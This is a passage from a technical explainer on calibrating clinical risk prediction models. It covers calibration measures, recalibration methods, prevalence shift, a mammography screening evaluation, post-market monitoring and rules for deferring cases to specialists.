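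The choice of bins doesn't always matter much. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models across patient groups, compared equal-width bins with bins containing equal numbers of patients in 1,248 sets of predictions. The average ECE was 0.069 with equal-width bins and 0.076 with equal-count bins, and both methods ranked the sets in nearly the same order. For a single set, however, the two values differed by up to 0.069.

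The average calibration error can be small even when the error in one bin is very large. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore suggests using the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, where large errors are especially undesirable. This may not be the error at the referral threshold, because the worst bin may be at 70% and the threshold elsewhere.

Many machine-learning papers calculate the ECE from answer confidence and accuracy instead of disease probability and disease frequency, which can hide errors in predicted risk. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026), for example, compares the estimated reliability of a model's answers with the share that are correct. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a bin of answers with 98% confidence includes both patients given a 2% probability of disease and patients given a 98% probability. Suppose the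 two groups are the same size, and the disease is present in 4% of the low-risk group and everyone in the high-risk group. Then 98% of the answers are correct and the ECE is zero, even though the low-risk group has twice the predicted risk.

### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise:

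Brier score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better, and no predictions score better on average than the true probabilities. But the score combines calibration with discrimination, and it also depends on how predictable the outcomes are. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that a model that gives every patient's exact risk has an expected score of 0.25 if all the risks are 50%, and of 0 only if every risk is 0% or 100%. A model that gives everyone the average risk scores 0.25 when half the patients have the disease and 0.09 when a tenth do, so a low score may show only that the disease is rare.

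On average, an error adds its square to the Brier score, whether it is an overestimate or an underestimate. The table compares how the two errors in the ovarian example affect each measure.

| | True risk 8%, predicted 4% | True risk 50%, predicted 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Gap that enters the ECE | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Amount added to the Brier score | 0.0016 | 0.04 |
| Decisions changed at the 6% threshold | all 1,000 | none |
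| Extra deaths or severe harms per 1,000 women | 18 | 0 |

The harmless error adds 5 times as much to the ECE and 25 times as much to the Brier score as the harmful one. A developer who used either measure to choose between two models could easily pick the one that does more harm.

Hoessly repeats another example in which an event has a 10% chance of happening. A prediction of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.1, and a prediction of 25% has a worse score of 0.1125. But with a referral threshold of 6%, the 25% prediction leads to the right decision, which is to refer the patient, who would be sent home with a prediction of 0%.

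Van Calster and colleagues discuss 32 performance measures and recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks in patients with and without the disease. They regard the ECE and the Brier score as acceptable but not essential. That seems right for referral decisions, because the calibration plot shows where the errors are and net benefit reflects the harm they do.

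### Why the AUC cannot detect miscalibration

The AUC depends only on the order of the patients' scores. A strictly increasing adjustment preserves that order, so it leaves the AUC unchanged.

Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100. The AUC would still be 0.91, but the probabilities would be too low to justify advanced surgery even for women who almost certainly have cancer.

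Flores and colleagues describe the AUC as measuring how well an ideally calibrated version of the model would perform, so the real model may perform much worse. They examined predictions of death in hospital in a public intensive-care dataset, where the AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients. Yet the predictions were badly miscalibrated for the African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for the Caucasian patients. Anyone who looked only at the AUC would have thought the model worked better for the African American patients, even though its probabilities were less reliable for them. The sample was too small to support general conclusions about the two groups.

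### When a model is worse than no model

Miscalibration can make using a model worse for a clinic than referring everyone or nobody. In *Calibration of risk prediction models*, Van Calster and Vickers (2015) used simulations to find out when this happens.

The researchers simulated 500,000 patients for each combination of disease frequency (1%, 20% or 70%) and discrimination (an AUC from 0.57 to 0.998). Each patient had one measurement, which tended to be higher in people with the disease. Because the researchers had chosen the distributions, they could calculate each patient's true risk. They then distorted these risks by changing the calibration intercept or slope, which left the ranking of patients and the AUC unchanged, and compared the net benefit before and after.

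| Kind of miscalibration | What happens to the predicted risks | Where the model can be worse than a simple policy |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | All too high | Worse than treating nobody, at thresholds above the disease frequency |
| Underestimation | All too low | Worse than treating everyone, at thresholds below the disease frequency |
| Overfitting | Too extreme | Both of the above |
| Underfitting | Too close to the average | Never |

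Miscalibration generally reduced net benefit, but the reduction was smaller when the model discriminated well or the threshold was close to the disease frequency. An overfitted model also has one predicted risk that is correct, and miscalibration does not reduce net benefit when the threshold is exactly at that value. When the disease frequency was 20% and the calibration slope was 0.25, this value was 28%.

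Which calibration error is more dangerous depends on whether the referral threshold is above or below the disease frequency. In the ADNEX data, 49% of women had cancer, far above the 6% threshold for ovarian tumours, so underestimating risk is the dangerous error, and ADNEX did underestimate it. In a general screening programme with a 3% threshold, far fewer than 3% of people have the cancer, so overestimating risk is the error that can make using a model worse than referring nobody.

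Van Calster and Vickers cite real examples that fit this pattern. The NICE Framingham model overestimated the risk of cardiovascular disease in British patients, about 7% of the women and 9% of the men developing it within ten years. Using the model was worse than treating nobody at thresholds of about 20% or more. In another study, 41% of men referred for a prostate biopsy had cancer. One model underestimated risks below 41%, and using it was worse than doing a biopsy on everyone at some low thresholds. Another model overestimated risks above 41%, and using it was worse than doing no biopsies at some high thresholds.

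### The testicular cancer case

Van Calster and Vickers also built a model for men treated with chemotherapy for testicular cancer that had spread. After chemotherapy, surgeons often remove the lymph nodes at the back of the abdomen in case they still contain cancer or a tumour called a teratoma. If only benign tissue is left, the operation has no benefit. The model estimated the probability of benign tissue from five predictors, including the size of the remaining mass and how much it had shrunk.

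The model's training data came from 150 patients at a Norwegian hospital, 52% of whom had only benign tissue. Among 315 patients in Indiana, 27% had only benign tissue. The AUC fell from 0.85 in Norway to a still respectable 0.77 in Indiana, but the calibration slope there was 0.53, which means the predictions were much too extreme.

The model predicts benign tissue, so a "positive" result means that the man can avoid surgery. At thresholds up to 15%, the model had a lower net benefit than operating on no one. Between 65% and 90%, it had a lower net benefit than operating on everyone. A threshold of 15% would mean skipping the operation for a man with an 85% chance of remaining tumour, which few surgeons would accept. The upper range is much more realistic, because leaving a tumour behind is usually worse than an unneeded operation.

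After recalibration, the model was no longer worse than either policy at any threshold. This shows that miscalibration caused the problem, but not how well the correction would work for new patients, because Van Calster and Vickers derived and tested it in the same 315 patients.

### What the crossings mean

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, explains these results with familiar quantities. If a model flags a share *s* of patients at threshold *t*, and PPV is its positive predictive value, then:

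net benefit = *s* × (PPV − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

A model has a net benefit above zero, and so does better than referring nobody, only if its PPV (the proportion of flagged patients who have the disease) is above *t*. In the testicular case, a net benefit below zero at a threshold of 70% means that fewer than 70% of the men with predictions of 70% or more had benign tissue.

Using the model differs from referring everyone only for the patients it doesn't flag, since flagged patients see the specialist under both policies. Not referring the unflagged patients is an improvement only if the disease frequency among them is below the threshold. ADNEX passed both tests at a threshold of 10% in the 894 women. Cancer was present in 72% of the 578 women it flagged and 6% of the other 316.

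Both tests use averages, so a model can pass them and still misplace many patients. Van Calster and colleagues proved in 2016 that a model whose calibration curve follows the diagonal is, on average, never worse than either simple policy. Hoessly adds that this guarantee holds for the whole population but can fail within a subgroup. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) note that miscalibration can also do harm in a model that beats both policies, and they recommend checking calibration even when a model passes both tests.

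### Calibration at the threshold

If everyone uses the same threshold, calibration matters only at that threshold. Flores and colleagues express this as the condition that patients' risks must fall on the same side of the threshold as their scores. A model can meet this condition even if its risk estimates are badly wrong away from the threshold.

Mishra and colleagues prove a related result for models whose scores rise with the true risk. Among versions of a model that rank patients in the same order, those calibrated at the threshold have the highest net benefit. Changing the probabilities without changing the order only moves the cutoff between referred and unreferred patients. Starting from the highest score, each referral is worthwhile until the true risk falls to the threshold, and a model calibrated at the threshold puts the cutoff at that point.

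In practice there is rarely only one threshold. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40% for ADNEX. If patients choose for themselves, or a hospital raises its threshold because the waiting list is long, the model has to be well calibrated across the whole range. If a woman's true risk is 50% but the model predicts 30%, the error doesn't change the decision at a threshold of 6%, but at 40% she would miss an operation she should have.

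Changes in prevalence have a similar effect, because they change which scores correspond to the threshold. If a clinic used ADNEX where 10% of tumours were malignant instead of 41%, and the signs of cancer were the same, a score of about 28% would mean a true risk of 6%, so the clinic's decisions would depend on how well the original model was calibrated around 28%. Flores and colleagues therefore propose setting a lower and an upper limit for the prevalence and averaging the net benefit between them, so that only errors in the relevant range count.

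### Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Recalibration adjusts a model's scores to match the known outcomes of a set of patients. The three common methods differ mainly in how flexible that adjustment can be.

Platt scaling, or logistic recalibration, fits the same line as the calibration slope, with both *a* and *b* free:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

It needs relatively little data because it estimates only two numbers. It can correct scores that are generally too high or too low, or too extreme or too moderate, but it can't straighten a calibration curve with several bends. Van Calster and colleagues used it to recalibrate ADNEX in the 894 women. The ratio of observed to expected cancers fell from 1.23 to 1.00, the ECE from 0.091 to 0.017 and the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118. The AUC stayed at 0.911.

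Despite these improvements, net benefit at a 10% threshold rose only from 0.443 to 0.444. The reported sensitivities and specificities imply that recalibration moved about 118 more women above the threshold, 13 of whom (about 11%) had cancer. Because that rate is barely above the threshold, flagging these women added little net benefit. Accuracy at that threshold fell from 79% to 69% because the recalibrated model flagged about 105 more benign tumours, so anyone judging by accuracy alone would have concluded that recalibration had made the model much worse.

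Temperature scaling is the usual choice for neural networks. It divides the network's raw outputs by a positive number *T*, the temperature, before they are converted into probabilities. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this means dividing the log-odds by *T*, which is Platt scaling with the intercept *a* fixed at zero. The developer chooses the *T* that best fits data held back from training. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found temperature scaling to be the simplest and fastest of the methods it compared, and often the most effective.

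Temperature scaling suits networks that are overconfident in both directions, because a temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%. It can't correct a model that underestimates risk throughout. With a temperature of 1.3, a prediction of 4% becomes 8%, but a prediction of 70% becomes 66%. For ADNEX, whose predictions were too low almost everywhere, that would correct the low predictions and make the high ones worse. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that temperature scaling doesn't affect classification accuracy. This is true when the model picks the most likely diagnosis, since no probability crosses 50%. But when patients are referred at a threshold of 6%, scaling can move many of them across it.

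Isotonic regression assumes only that the risk never falls as the score rises. The algorithm orders patients by score and merges neighbouring groups when the group with the higher score has the lower disease frequency. It gives each merged group the average frequency and continues until no such pairs remain. Suppose three equally large groups have scores of 2%, 4% and 6%, and observed frequencies of 3%, 9% and 5%. The algorithm leaves the first at 3% and merges the other two at 7%. Isotonic regression can correct almost any bend in the curve, but with few patients it also fits random noise. It can also remove distinctions that the original score made, because patients in a merged group receive the same probability.

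### What recalibration can't do

Platt scaling with a positive slope and temperature scaling (for a yes-or-no diagnosis) are both strictly increasing adjustments, so they can't improve the model's ranking of patients. If a patient without cancer has a higher score than a patient with cancer, it will still be higher after recalibration. Changing the order requires new information about the patients or better use of the existing information. The testicular cancer model still had an AUC of 0.77 in Indiana after its probabilities had improved.

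Ordinary Platt scaling may also leave errors at the threshold, because it fits all the patients and most of them may have risks away from it. Mishra and colleagues propose two alternatives. One gives more weight to patients whose risk is near the threshold, and the other accepts only adjustments whose net benefit is close to the highest possible. They report net benefit divided by prevalence, so a perfect model scores 1. In a simulation where predicted risks were too low around a 30% threshold and too high elsewhere, the original model scored 0.430. With 5,000 patients for recalibration, ordinary Platt scaling raised the score to 0.455 and the new methods raised it to about 0.50. With 500 patients, the weighted method was no better than ordinary Platt scaling.

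They also applied the methods to an American calculator of cardiovascular risk, which guidelines use with a 7.5% threshold for statin treatment. Among 538 Black men in a long-running study, the average predicted ten-year risk was 12.5%, but only 7.1% had a cardiovascular event. After correcting for testing the methods on the same men used to fit them, the score was 0.165 with ordinary recalibration and 0.295 with the weighted method. The second figure has a confidence interval of 0.013 to 0.577, so this is weak evidence that the weighted method is better. In the full group of 4,830 people, ordinary recalibration was already close to the best possible.

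Mishra and colleagues warn against recalibrating every miscalibrated model automatically, because the cause may be a measurement that differs between hospitals, which is better to fix directly if possible. A clinic that can't change the software can get the same referral decisions by changing the cut-off. For ADNEX in the 894 women, a cut-off of about 4% on the original scores would select roughly the same patients as 10% after recalibration. But the software would still display the wrong probabilities, so a woman who wanted surgery only if her risk was above 10% could see 5% and wrongly decide against surgery.

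## Loss of calibration in new hospitals and patient groups

A model that is well calibrated for one set of patients, with or without recalibration, may give the wrong probabilities at another hospital, or at the same hospital a few years later.

### Why diagnostic models lose calibration

Models often lose calibration in a new setting because the disease is more or less common there. Van Amsterdam (2024) explains in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* why this harms a diagnostic model's calibration but not its discrimination.

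A heart attack produces changes on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. People having a heart attack have much the same ECGs whether they go to a GP or to a cardiac unit, and the same is roughly true of people who aren't having one. The AUC compares a model's scores for these two groups, so it doesn't depend on how many people are in each. But a much larger share of the people in a cardiac unit are having a heart attack, so the same ECG means a higher risk there. A model built in the cardiac unit will therefore overestimate the risk of the GP's patients.

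In models that predict future disease, by contrast, calibration tends to carry over to a new clinic while the AUC changes. Age and cholesterol help to cause heart attacks, so if two clinics differ only in their patients' ages and cholesterol levels, a person with given values has the same risk at both. Van Amsterdam compared AUCs across 1,170 validation studies of cardiovascular models and found that they varied more for models of future disease than for diagnostic models. Only 16 of those studies concerned diagnostic models, so this is weak evidence about diagnosis.

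A model can lose calibration over time, just as it can when it moves to another hospital. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), a British model of cardiovascular risk predicted too many cases in later years. The error was not large, and it fits earlier research showing a fall in the incidence of the disease. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) adds doctors' reactions to the model and changes in measurement and clinical practice as causes. If doctors treat the people a model flags, fewer of them fall ill, and the predictions look too high.

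### The prevalence correction

If only the prevalence has changed, a short formula corrects each patient's odds of disease, and so the probabilities:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new setting / odds of disease in the old setting)

By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of disease are the odds for the whole group multiplied by a factor that reflects how strongly the patient's own results point to disease. The correction replaces the old group's odds with the new group's.

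Suppose ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, gives a woman a 30% risk of cancer. In the data that Wynants and colleagues used, 41% of the tumours were malignant, but at her clinic only 5% are. (ADNEX already takes into account whether the hospital is a specialist cancer centre, so this example is simplified.)

- Her old odds are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429.
- The ratio of the two settings' odds is (0.05 / 0.95) / (0.41 / 0.59) = 0.076.
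- Her new odds are 0.429 × 0.076 = 0.032, which is a risk of about 3%.

With a threshold of 6%, the woman would have an operation based on the uncorrected score but not the corrected one. At this clinic, a risk of 6% corresponds to a score of about 46%, so using uncorrected scores would mean that every woman with a score between 6% and 46% had an operation the threshold doesn't justify. The correction also depends on a good estimate of the local prevalence. If 10% of the clinic's tumours were malignant instead of 5%, the woman's risk would be 6.4%, which is above the threshold.

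The correction for prevalence adds the same amount to every patient's score on the log-odds scale. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it only multiplies the log-odds. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, demonstrated the problem on 30 medical imaging tasks, using test sets in which the most common diagnosis was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. The calibration error generally grew with the change in prevalence, and temperature scaling did not prevent it. A correction based on estimated prevalence kept the error close to zero, even when the estimates were slightly off. However, the researchers created these changes by resampling images from a single source, so only the prevalence could differ. They also reviewed 53 papers that had used the same data and found that only one mentioned recalibration.

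### Artificially balanced training data

Developers often change the prevalence themselves. If a disease is rare, a model can be very accurate by predicting that nobody has it, so developers may add more examples of the disease to the training data or give each one more weight. This can help the model recognise the disease, but it also makes the disease seem much more common than it is.

Bao, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Structured MOAKS-based MRI features for predicting medial joint space narrowing progression*, built a model that uses knee MRI findings to predict whether the joint space will narrow over four years. About 10% of the knees in the training data got worse, but the training weights gave them as much influence as all the others combined. In the test data, the average predicted risk was 43.2%, but only 9.3% of the knees got worse. The model's Brier score was 0.188, worse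 than the 0.084 that would come from giving every knee a 9.3% risk. Platt scaling on separate patients lowered the average prediction to about 11% and the Brier score to 0.070. The prevalence correction gives a similar answer without using any outcomes. It changes a score of 43% to about 8%, assuming the model was trained as though half the knees got worse.

EchoNext-Mini uses an ECG to estimate the chance that a patient has any of 11 heart problems, which could help decide who needs a heart ultrasound. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 45,878 patients at another hospital. Its estimate of the chance of having at least one problem was about right, averaging 44% compared with 47% observed. Its estimates for the individual problems were too high on average, at between 28%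 and 42%, when each problem was present in between 0.6% and 22% of patients.

Otabor and colleagues corrected the estimates using only the prevalence of each problem in the model's training data. For aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, the average prediction fell from 40% to within a percentage point of the true rate of 5.1%. For fluid around the heart, it fell from 39% to about 2%, still more than three times the true rate, because the problem was rarer at this hospital than in the training data. Platt scaling with the hospital's own outcomes removed the remaining average error. A correction that needs no local outcomes is therefore worth making, but the remaining error may be large enough to put patients on the wrong side of a low threshold.

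### When the prevalence correction is wrong

The correction assumes label shift, meaning that the disease's prevalence has changed but its signs in sick and healthy people have not. This assumption can easily fail. A screening programme finds smaller and earlier tumours than a hospital clinic does, so the signs of disease differ as well as its prevalence. A new scanner can change the images of both sick and healthy people.

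Suppose a new scanner doubles the odds that a model gives to every patient, so a patient with a true risk of 4% gets a score of about 8%. Halving the odds would correct this. If the hospital instead takes the higher scores as a sign that the disease has become more common and doubles the odds again, the score rises to about 14%.

This mistake is easy to make because the two changes can affect the model's scores in similar ways. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to tell them apart without knowing which patients are ill. The software estimates the new prevalence from the model's scores and resamples the old images to match it. It then compares the resampled images with the new ones, using a second neural network that has learned general features of such images. If the two sets no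 longer differ, only the prevalence has changed. Otherwise something else has changed too, such as the scanner or the mix of patients.

In samples of 250 mammography examinations, comparing scores alone detected 25% of scanner changes, while nearly all the methods that compared image features detected at least 80%. Comparing scores worked much better than comparing image features for detecting changes in prevalence, so a hospital needs both kinds of comparison.

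*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* describes a method that corrects for scanner changes automatically, assuming that prevalence has stayed roughly the same. The paper advises against using the method when the cause of the change is unknown. *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* notes that predictions generally cannot be corrected for a new setting without assuming what kind of change has occurred.

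### Google's mammography system in the NHS

These problems appeared together in an evaluation of Google's breast screening software. Two specialists normally read each mammogram in the NHS, and Google intends the software to replace the second. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the software first on old mammograms and then on new ones as they arrived. Google Research staff co-wrote the paper.

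The retrospective study covered 115,973 women from five screening services, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016. The researchers counted any cancer found within 39 months of the mammogram, including those missed at screening. By this standard, the software found 54.1% of the cancers and the first human reader found 43.7%. The software had slightly lower specificity than the first reader (94.3% compared with 95.2%) and would have recalled more women for further tests (6.5% compared with 5.5%).

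The prospective study covered 9,266 women at 12 sites of two London services and ran for about two months in the winter of 2023–24. The software read each mammogram, but its results did not affect anyone's care. The researchers had set a cut-off for each service using older data. After about two weeks, the software was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers were recalling 3.8% and 5.3%.

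The AUC was 0.98, the same as in the retrospective study when cancer was defined comparably. Screening found cancer in 0.79% of the women, compared with about 0.8% in the retrospective study, so the prevalence correction would have made almost no difference. Kelly and colleagues attributed the change to several developments in the eight years between the two sets of mammograms, including new X-ray machines. In the retrospective data, the software had already recalled more of the women imaged on a newer Hologic machine (10.9%) than of those imaged on an older one (6.3%).

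The researchers could not reset the cut-off by checking calibration, because they didn't yet know which women had cancer. Instead, they aimed to keep the software's recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, and to limit how many cases would go to a panel to settle disagreements. The first reader recalled 4.7% of women at both services. After the reset, the software recalled 6.7% at the first service, which met the recall target, but still recalled 10% at the second.

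A recall rate is a practical early warning because it is available within days. But a cut-off that produces the expected number of recalls may not be set at the right level of risk. If a service began screening women with a higher rate of cancer, its recall rate should rise, and a target based on past recalls would counteract that rise. Kelly and colleagues say that the software was not perfectly calibrated to give a probability of disease, and suggest adding a calibration model might make it easier to set cut-offs across sites.

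### Errors that an average hides

Good average calibration can hide a serious error for a small group. Suppose a model gives 1,000 people a 6% risk. For 900 of them the true risk is 5%, and for the other 100 it is 15%. Sixty people have the disease, as predicted, so the model looks well calibrated. But with a referral threshold of 10%, it would refer none of the 100 people whose true risk is 15%.

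Finding such errors takes a lot of data. Kelly and colleagues saw no worrying differences between groups at the cut-offs they used, although the software somewhat overestimated risk for Asian women and for women in their fifties. Their data included only 21 cancers in women of mixed ethnicity. The researchers estimate that a reliable comparison of sensitivity needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, which would require screening about 19,000 to 25,000 women per group at the rate found in London. The whole prospective study had 73 cancers.

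Rare conditions raise a similar problem, which affects deferral, where a model leaves a case to a clinician instead of deciding it. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) studied models that identify 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. Their main model, MedFuse, which combines chest X-rays with health records, had an average calibration error of only 2 percentage points. But the error averaged 49 points among patients who had a given condition and 9 points among those who didn't. The condition with the lowest overall error, a group of upper respiratory diseases, had an error of 92 points among patients who had it.

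These figures exaggerate the miscalibration. If a model gives 100 patients a 5% risk and five of them have the condition, it is perfectly calibrated, but its prediction is 95 percentage points too low for those five. A well-calibrated model can therefore have large errors among sick patients simply because it can't distinguish them from healthy ones.

That is still enough to harm deferral, however. The models deferred the cases they were most uncertain about, those with a probability near 50%. A patient with a rare condition often has a much lower probability, so the model confidently predicts "no" and the case is not deferred. Lechuga López and colleagues removed the most uncertain predictions step by step and measured the AUC among the rest, which should have risen if deferral worked well. Averaged over all steps and conditions, MedFuse's AUC was 0.705, lower than the 0.739 it achieved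 without deferral. The results were worst for conditions with the largest errors among patients who had them.

Part of this fall in AUC may come from how the AUC is calculated. When a condition is rare, the patients whose predicted risk is closest to 50% are often the ones at highest risk. Referring them to a clinician benefits them, but it lowers the AUC by removing the easiest cases from the calculation. It does not help sick patients with low scores, because they are not referred.

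The researchers also trained MedFuse with extra weight on the rare conditions. Its average AUC with deferral rose to 0.764, but the improvement was rarely statistically significant for individual conditions, and the overall calibration error more than doubled, from 2.1 to 4.9 points. Extra weight on rare cases had similarly made the knee model's probabilities less reliable.

### Recalibrate first or find the cause first

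The case for recalibrating every model in every new setting is that calibration often fails, the statistical fix takes little effort, and patients are at risk until somebody applies it. Some researchers want hospitals to keep validating models locally for as long as they use them.

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, argue that hospitals should find out why a model is miscalibrated before recalibrating it. They imagine a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. It works at Hospital A but is miscalibrated at Hospital B, because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently. Recalibrating it to Hospital B's patients produces a second model. If Hospital B's methods are unusual, the second model will be worse than the original almost everywhere else. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's methods, the second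 model will soon be worse at Hospital B too.

Prostate cancer provides a real example. Researchers tend to record any family history of the disease, including a mild case in an elderly distant relative, while busy clinics record only the striking cases. A family history in a clinic's records is therefore a stronger sign of risk than one in research data. Once this difference is known, every clinic can account for it without collecting new data. With local recalibration, each clinic would have to correct the same error separately, and many could not. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, often with fewer than five beds, so checking a sepsis model separately in each would be impractical.

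The mammography study supports this argument. A service with both old and new X-ray machines could set a single cut-off that gave the right overall recall rate, but the software would probably still recall too many women imaged on the new machines and too few of those imaged on the old ones. The cut-off would also be wrong again once the service replaced its last old machine. Otabor and colleagues did look for a cause, by running EchoNext-Mini on its original test data. They found the same overestimates, so the fault was in the model, not the second hospital.

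The cause of lost calibration matters most when using the model has changed patients' outcomes. If patients flagged as high-risk do well because doctors treat them, recalibrating the model to their good results would lower the predicted risk for similar future patients, who might then not be treated.

But an investigation can take months and may not find the cause. Meanwhile, a clinic that knows its model gives 4% to patients whose risk is 8% can't reasonably keep using those scores with a 6% threshold. Swaminathan and colleagues don't oppose recalibration once somebody has looked into the cause, and they accept that even a partial explanation can be enough to act on. It is sensible to change the cut-off or stop using the scores as soon as the error is clear, and to treat either step as temporary until someone finds the cause.

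### Monitoring and regulation

Monitoring calibration directly is not difficult once the outcomes are known. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) describes a test that sorts patients into fixed risk groups and keeps four running totals for each group, including the observed and expected numbers of cases. Each new patient changes the totals for one group, so the hospital doesn't need to revisit old records. Restarting the totals every month or quarter shows whether calibration is drifting. In simulations with 2,000 patients, the test detected a calibration slope of 0.8 in 99% of runs.

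Outcomes are hard to obtain. A biopsy result may take days, but a cancer that breast screening missed may not be found for three years. Patients whom a model clears often have no definitive test, so a hospital may know much more about its false positives than its false negatives. Recall rates and changes in the images can be measured sooner, but they can show only that something has changed. In the London study, recall rates varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to detect.

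Reporting standards apply to published studies and do not cover how a model later performs in a hospital. The main standard for prediction models is TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist that Otabor and colleagues followed. It includes items on how researchers assessed performance, including calibration, and on results for important patient groups.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI in the United States. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes an appendix on validating performance and an example "model card", a short summary of a model and its performance. According to the regulatory affairs society RAPS, the draft also recommends how and when manufacturers should describe their plans for monitoring a device after it goes on sale. These recommendations are not binding. The FDA has put a final version on the B-list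 of its guidance agenda, the lower of two priority levels.

The FDA also has final guidance on software updates, first issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes future changes to its software and how it will test them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change that follows the plan doesn't need a new application if the device remains safe and effective. Planned recalibration seems well suited to this, and Kelly and colleagues mention such plans as one way to support continuous monitoring. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to write the changes they can foresee into the plan, but changes to handle a scanner that isn't on the market yet would be harder to foresee.

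*Sharp focus* (Harvey, 2026) reports that Britain, the European Union and the United States all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use in 2026, and warns that a decline in performance can go unnoticed for months. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, December 2026) reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices but has no central system for tracking how they perform in use, and that a new FDA contract is intended to develop one.

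## Rules for passing a case to a specialist

A single referral threshold divides patients into those who see a specialist and those who don't. Software that works without a clinician reviewing every case can choose among three options. It can clear the patient, start treatment or a biopsy at once, or defer to a specialist. The best choice depends on the cost of the specialist's time, how often the specialist is wrong, and the consequences of the model's own errors.

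### Chow's reject option

The third choice comes from research on pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out when a recognition system should decline to classify an item. Suppose a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and declining has a loss of *c*. The expected loss from answering is the chance of being wrong, which is 1 minus the answer confidence, so the system should decline whenever that chance is greater than *c*.

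For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this means declining when the disease probability is between *c* and 1 − *c*, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out. If *c* is 0.2, the system declines when the probability is between 20% and 80%. If *c* is 0.5 or more, declining never helps, because the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time.

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, argue that medical models should abstain when they are very uncertain. But Chow's rule, in this simple form, fits medicine badly. It treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, and it assigns the same penalty to every abstention, regardless of who takes over the case or how often they are wrong. It also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections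 when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

### Clear, act or ask

Suppose a missed disease costs 100, a false alarm costs 5, and a specialist's review costs 1. Correct decisions cost nothing. For a patient with disease probability *p*, the expected costs are:

- Clear the patient: 100 × *p*
- Act at once: 5 × (1 − *p*)
- Ask a specialist who is never wrong: 1

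If the specialist is always right, referring a patient has a lower expected loss than clearing them when *p* is above 1%, and a lower expected loss than acting when *p* is below 80%. The specialist should therefore see every patient between those two thresholds. Without a specialist, acting would become better than clearing at 5/105, or about 4.8%, by the ordinary threshold formula.

Real specialists make mistakes. If this one misses 10% of disease and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, the cost of asking becomes:

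1 + (0.1 × 100 × *p*) + (0.1 × 5 × (1 − *p*)) = 1.5 + 9.5*p*

Setting this equal to the cost of clearing gives a lower limit of about 1.7%, and setting it equal to the cost of acting gives an upper limit of about 24%.

| Disease probability | Clear | Act | Ask a perfect specialist | Ask one with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 4.98 | 1.00 | 1.55 |
| 5% | 5.00 | 4.75 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
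| 15% | 15.00 | 4.25 | 1.00 | 2.93 |
| 50% | 50.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 6.25 |
| 90% | 90.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 10.05 |

Allowing for the specialist's errors barely changes the lower risk limit for referral but cuts the upper one from 80% to 24%. If the clinic acts on all of 100 patients with a 50% risk, 50 healthy people have a false alarm, at a total cost of 250. A specialist would spare 45 of those people, saving 225, but would also send home 5 who are ill, at a cost of 500.

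The calculation assumes that the specialist ignores the model's score and has the final word. A specialist who took the score into account would do less harm at 50%, but would also do little good. Like any test, this specialist's opinion can change the decision only within a range of starting probabilities, here from about 0.6% to 31%.

If the review costs 3 instead of 1, the band shrinks to between about 3.9% and 10.3%. At a cost of about 3.8, the band disappears, and no patient should go to this specialist for an opinion. As the cost rises, the last patients still worth referring are those at 4.8%, because clearing and acting are equally bad there and an opinion is worth most.

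### Probability, confidence or a queue

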